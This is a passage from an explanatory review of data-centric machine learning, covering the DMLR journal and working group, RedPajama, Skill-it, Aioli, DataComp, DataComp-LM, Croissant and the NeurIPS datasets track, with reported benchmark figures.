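*Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of almost 6 million images for training models that run on tiny, low-power devices and detect whether a person is in view. Mark Mazumder, who led the DataPerf paper, is a co-author. Models trained on Wake Vision were up to 6.6% more accurate than models trained on the previous standard dataset, which had about 123,000 images. Banbury and colleagues also found that small models are more sensitive to label errors than large ones, which is another reason to doubt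 that results from DataPerf's small classifiers would apply to large models.

Some papers introduce no new dataset or algorithm. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024), by Sasha Luccioni and Kate Crawford, appeared in DMLR's first volume and examines successive versions of ImageNet. They found duplicates, erroneous images, dehumanising content and a lack of consent. Their main objection is that a dataset should not sort human identities into fixed categories by appearance alone, an ethical objection that would apply even to a clean dataset.

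The team behind DataPerf's acquisition task published an account of the task in DMLR's second volume in 2025.

Much of the journal's output is not data-centric AI in the strict sense. A 2026 paper on EEG readings, for example, assembles 30 datasets and compares classifiers on them, so the data stay fixed while the models change, as in model-centric research. DMLR is a journal about data in machine learning more broadly, and its stated scope includes prompt design and environments for reinforcement learning.

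DMLR has had its most productive year so far in 2026, and JMLR's website still listed it as part of the family in August, but the journal's own home page is out of date. That month, the latest news on the page was from July 2024. The page also listed the journal's ISSN, the number that libraries and indexes use to identify a periodical, as "currently pending". The journal does not appear to have received one, which could make its papers harder to find through library catalogues. DMLR's home page and submission guide do not give an acceptance rate, so it is unclear whether the journal is more or less selective than the NeurIPS track.

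### The working group

MLCommons also has a working group called DMLR, which is separate from the journal but run by the same community. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* lists Lilith Bat-Leah, Max Bartolo and Praveen Paritosh as the group's chairs, and does not list Zhang as one. Bat-Leah is also the only person who helped to organise all three DMLR workshops.

The group maintains DataPerf and Dynabench, the platform that hosts DataPerf's scores. Its central question is whether machine learning would progress faster if people and models kept producing new test data together. Fixed tests saturate, and models can exploit quirks in how people labelled them. In dynamic collection, people look for cases that current models get wrong and add them to the next test. Adversarial Nibbler, DataPerf's search for harmful images, worked in a similar way.

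As of July 2025, the group was scheduled to meet twice a month. It aimed to hold three workshops a year at major conferences, add three tasks a year to Dynabench, and measure and improve the quality of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It was also still looking for sustainable funding. The group seems unlikely to meet its workshop target, since there were only two DMLR workshops in 2024 and apparently none afterwards. It is unclear whether it has found sustainable funding or is still meeting in late 2026.

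## What became of the agenda (2023 to 2026)

DataPerf had left out large language models, but Zhang was working on them by 2023. At Together AI he helped build the RedPajama training datasets, and he co-wrote Skill-it, which presents a method for choosing a language model's training data. A different group built DataComp, a much larger benchmark for datasets, and named DataPerf as a predecessor. Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, and a NeurIPS track for papers about datasets developed in parallel. People from the DMLR community worked on both, but that does not show that DataPerf or the workshops led to either.

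### RedPajama

Meta described the training data of its first LLaMA language models in a technical report but did not release the data. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Together AI and its partners tried to rebuild it. Zhang is the last of the paper's 19 authors, and machine-learning papers usually list a senior researcher last. Xiaozhe Yao, who ran DataPerf's debugging challenge with Zhang, is also an author.

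The first version contains about 1.2 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. About 87% of them come from Common Crawl, directly or through C4, an older filtered selection from the same archive. The rest come from GitHub, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

Copying Meta's recipe took some guesswork, because the technical report described each source in only about a paragraph. For example, Meta had used a classifier to discard low-quality web pages, but did not say which crawls it had used or give details of the classifier. The RedPajama team picked five crawls, trained its own classifier on pages that Wikipedia cites, and set a cutoff that left about as much text as Meta had. The team also included Books3, a collection of books, but later removed it over copyright.

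To check the copy of Meta's training data, Weber and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The larger one scored 4.1 points below Meta's 7-billion-parameter model on HELM, a suite of language tests. They suspect that their data differed slightly from Meta's, but they also had to use older chips, which required less suitable arithmetic and smaller learning steps. It is therefore impossible to tell from this experiment how much of the gap came from the data.

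The second version covers 84 crawls from 2014 to 2023, in five languages, and contains more than 100 trillion tokens. The RedPajama team kept pages that most dataset builders would consider poor and delete, and attached 46 quality measurements to each document in a subset of about 50 trillion tokens. Some measurements describe the writing, such as the share of words in capitals or of lines that end in an ellipsis. Others record how repetitive a page is, whether it contains words from a blocklist, how closely it resembles Wikipedia or books, and whether it duplicates another page. Users can combine these to reproduce an existing filter or make a new one without processing the crawls again.

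Weber and colleagues tested filters by training a model with 468 million parameters on each filtered dataset. The model trained on one unfiltered crawl from 2023 had an average benchmark score of 36.4. Removing exact duplicates left the score almost unchanged, at 36.2. The best combination of filters, which removed near-duplicates and applied DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, scored 37.6. RefinedWeb, a rival dataset, scored 37.9. Their own filters' scores fell in a fairly narrow range, from 35.3 to 37.6, although they wanted to show that different filters could produce "wildly different" models. When they tested two filters on a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the scores were 50.0 and 47.9, against 52.0 for RefinedWeb. They didn't train a model of that size on unfiltered data, so the gain from filtering there is unknown.

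RedPajama has nevertheless been used in working systems. Weber and colleagues list Snowflake's Arctic, Salesforce's XGen and the Allen Institute's OLMo among the models trained on it.

### Choosing the mixture

Developers who use an open dataset still have to decide how much of each kind of text to use. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) propose basing that decision on the skills the text teaches. Mayee Chen of Stanford is the first author, and Zhang is the fifth of seven.

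The idea is that some skills make others easier to learn. In one test, a model trained on equal parts of four tasks: writing and answering questions in Spanish, and doing the same in English. Its loss (a measure of prediction error) on writing Spanish questions ended up 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task, though it had seen a quarter as many examples of it.

Skill-it first measures these relationships through short training runs on individual skills or pairs of skills. The main training then proceeds in rounds. After each round, the program measures the model's loss on every skill and sets the next mixture, giving each skill i a weight of

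w(i) = exp(η × Σ A(i, j) × L(j))

The sum covers every skill j that the developer wants the model to learn. A(i, j) is how much training on skill i helps with skill j, L(j) is the total loss on skill j over the last few rounds, and η controls how strongly the mixture responds. Each skill's share of the next round is its weight divided by the total weight of all skills.

Suppose that grammar helps with grammar and translation, while translation helps only with itself, and that every effect has a strength of 1. If both losses are 1 and η is 1, the weights are e² and e, so grammar gets 73% of the next round. Once the loss has fallen to 0.1 for grammar and 0.8 for translation, grammar's share drops to 52%. The method thus favors grammar at first and shifts toward translation as the model learns grammar.

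Skill-it's largest gain was on an artificial logic puzzle, where it was about 36 percentage points more accurate than random selection. On a collection of real language tasks, its average loss was only 3.2% lower than with random selection. When the only goal was to detect a writer's stance, its loss was 13.6% lower than after training on that task alone, but much of that improvement came just from adding the prerequisite skills in equal amounts.

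Chen and colleagues also tried Skill-it on RedPajama, using a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on a trillion tokens. Training it on another 1 billion tokens in Skill-it's mixture raised accuracy more than training it on another 3 billion drawn evenly from the seven sources. This test used one fixed mixture, so it supports choosing the proportions but provides little evidence about the order. The method also depends on dividing the data into the right skills. When they divided one set of instructions by type, sampling evenly across the types was barely better than sampling at random.

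Mayee Chen and Christopher Ré later worked, without Zhang, on a test that was less favorable to Skill-it. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2025) compared Skill-it and three other mixing methods with giving every source an equal share, using six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. None of the four methods consistently did better than equal shares, and each did worse on at least one combination, even though they required extra training runs.

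The methods assumed a reasonable relationship between the mixture and the loss, but estimated its strength badly. Chen and colleagues proposed a replacement, Aioli, which keeps updating the estimates during training. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, though the average improvement was small (0.27 points of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text).

These models had only 160 million parameters, and the scoring weighted every source equally, which favours equal shares. DoReMi, one of the methods tested, is designed instead to improve results on the source where the model does worst. Still, equal shares are easy to try, and a developer would need a good reason to start with anything more elaborate.

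### DataComp and its successor

Most of a web crawl may not be worth using at all, so choosing proportions is only part of the problem. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for selecting training data. Entrants choose from 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, or bring their own, and a fixed program uses the data to train a CLIP-style model, which learns to match images with text. The benchmark then tests the model on 38 tasks. Every model at a given scale processes the same number of examples during training, including repeats, so it makes more passes over a smaller dataset.

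At the largest scale, a model trained on the whole pool classified 72.3% of images correctly on ImageNet. The best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs and raised this to 79.2%. It selected images that resembled ImageNet's training images and had well-matched captions, so ImageNet is a rather generous test of this filter. The average score over all 38 tasks rose less, from 62.1 to 66.3. Random selection did not help, and smaller random subsets produced worse models.

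DataComp has the same basic design as DataPerf. Gadre and colleagues cite both DataPerf and Zhang and Zou's DCBench as earlier small-scale competitions, but do not say they took the design from either. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) also cite DataPerf in *DataComp-LM*, and they thank Lilith Bat-Leah and Praveen Paritosh, two chairs of the DMLR working group, for feedback, which is a direct but modest connection to the community. Zhang is not an author of either paper.

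DataComp-LM applies the format to language models. Its pool contains 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and entrants can use models with 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Ten ways of preparing the data ranked similarly at small and large scales, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. This partly addresses the worry that small experiments are a poor guide to large models, but the result applies only to language models that share a recipe, not to DataPerf's small classifiers.

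The best filter that Li and colleagues tested was a simple program that scores a document by its words and short phrases. They trained it to recognise text resembling model instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum for plain explanations, then kept the top 10% of documents. An earlier version of this filter raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score over 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Two more elaborate methods, ranking pages by their links and removing pages with similar meanings, scored slightly below the initial 27.5.

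Li and colleagues also tested the recipe behind LLaMA and RedPajama, which adds books, Wikipedia and other selected sources to web text. On the same scale, the results were:

| Web text | Alone | With selected sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's Common Crawl portion | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DataComp-LM's filtered text | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Adding the extra sources made up for weak filtering but made results worse once the filtering was good. These sources may still help with particular abilities. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to the data for their largest model.

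RedPajama has another weakness. Both versions use the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from web pages, and filtering with the 46 quality measurements cannot restore text that this extraction lost or garbled. Li and colleagues found that extracting the text again from the original pages raised scores from 20.7 to at least 24.1.

### Describing and publishing datasets

Croissant addresses the more practical problem that every dataset has its own layout. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues introduced it in *Croissant* (2024) as a common format for describing which files a dataset contains and how a program can read them. The format leaves the data unchanged and extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their contents (Google Research, *Croissant*).

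Croissant is an MLCommons project, like DataPerf. Luis Oala, Peter Mattson, Manil Maskey and Joaquin Vanschoren co-wrote both the Croissant paper and the *DMLR* editorial. Zhang is listed as a contributor to the format but is not named on the paper.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced version 1.1 of Croissant, which can record where each file or record came from, who processed it and what uses its owner permits. MLCommons counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, while the ODI, an institute that promotes open data, reports more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Hugging Face and Kaggle generate these descriptions automatically, so the totals mostly reflect decisions by a few platforms. They also do not measure data quality, because a dataset can have a valid description even if many of its labels are wrong.

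NeurIPS has given researchers a stronger reason to fill in the details. Its datasets track began in 2021, a year before the first DataPerf workshop, so DataPerf cannot have prompted it. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung wrote that the conference had been accepting fewer than five papers a year that mainly proposed new datasets. They cited the data cascades study and thanked Isabelle Guyon and Neil Lawrence, later editors of the DMLR journal, for comments. The track and the journal thus share an argument and involve several of the same people.

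The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 174 of 484 papers in its first year, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. The track accepted 25.3% in 2024, almost the same share as the main conference. Whatever the cause, publishing work on data at a leading conference is far more common than it was in 2020.

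In 2025 the track began requiring public hosting and a Croissant file for every new dataset. NeurIPS (2025) reports that 11.9% of initial submissions lacked licence information and that few authors used Croissant's optional fields for biases and sensitive content. In a survey, 58% of responding authors thought the new rules had made reviews fairer or more thorough. Only 155 of the 2,680 reviewers responded, and 11% of those respondents had not looked at the datasets directly.

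The organisers tightened the rules again the next year. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) made information about limitations, biases and intended use compulsory.

The track also has a new name, Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS still welcomes training data, but authors must explain how to assess the models that use it, not just release a large collection. In 2025, 84% of accepted papers already introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation.

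### Closed training data

The main difficulty for the agenda is that training data has shifted from open to private, as Oala and colleagues described. Li and colleagues found similar secrecy even among developers who let anyone download their models. Meta, Mistral and Google had released Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with at most a rough description of the training data.

Companies that release a finished model but keep its dataset may do so because the data is valuable, as advocates of data-centric AI argued, or because releasing it carries legal risk. Oala and colleagues take the first view of OpenAI, whose data they call a "value-generating asset". But they also mention lawsuits against companies that use text from the web, and the RedPajama team had to withdraw Books3 because of copyright. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't show how much of a model's quality comes from its data.

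The other reading is that secrecy limits what public research can achieve. The RedPajama team, for example, could not find out whether its dataset matched Meta's. Even some public datasets depend on private ones. DataComp's best filter used OpenAI's CLIP models to score images and captions, and OpenAI has not released the data that trained them.

DataComp-LM is the best evidence that public research can still achieve a lot. Li and colleagues used public data to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train. In later revisions of the paper, Li and colleagues cite newer projects that built on their work, including Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2. Public research on training data therefore continued into 2025.

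But Llama 3 8B was small even in 2024, and Li and colleagues could not afford to test anything larger than 7 billion parameters. A single run at their benchmark's largest scale takes about 7,300 hours on an H100, a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Opening the private datasets would let outsiders inspect the data, but few could afford to test how changing it affects a leading model.
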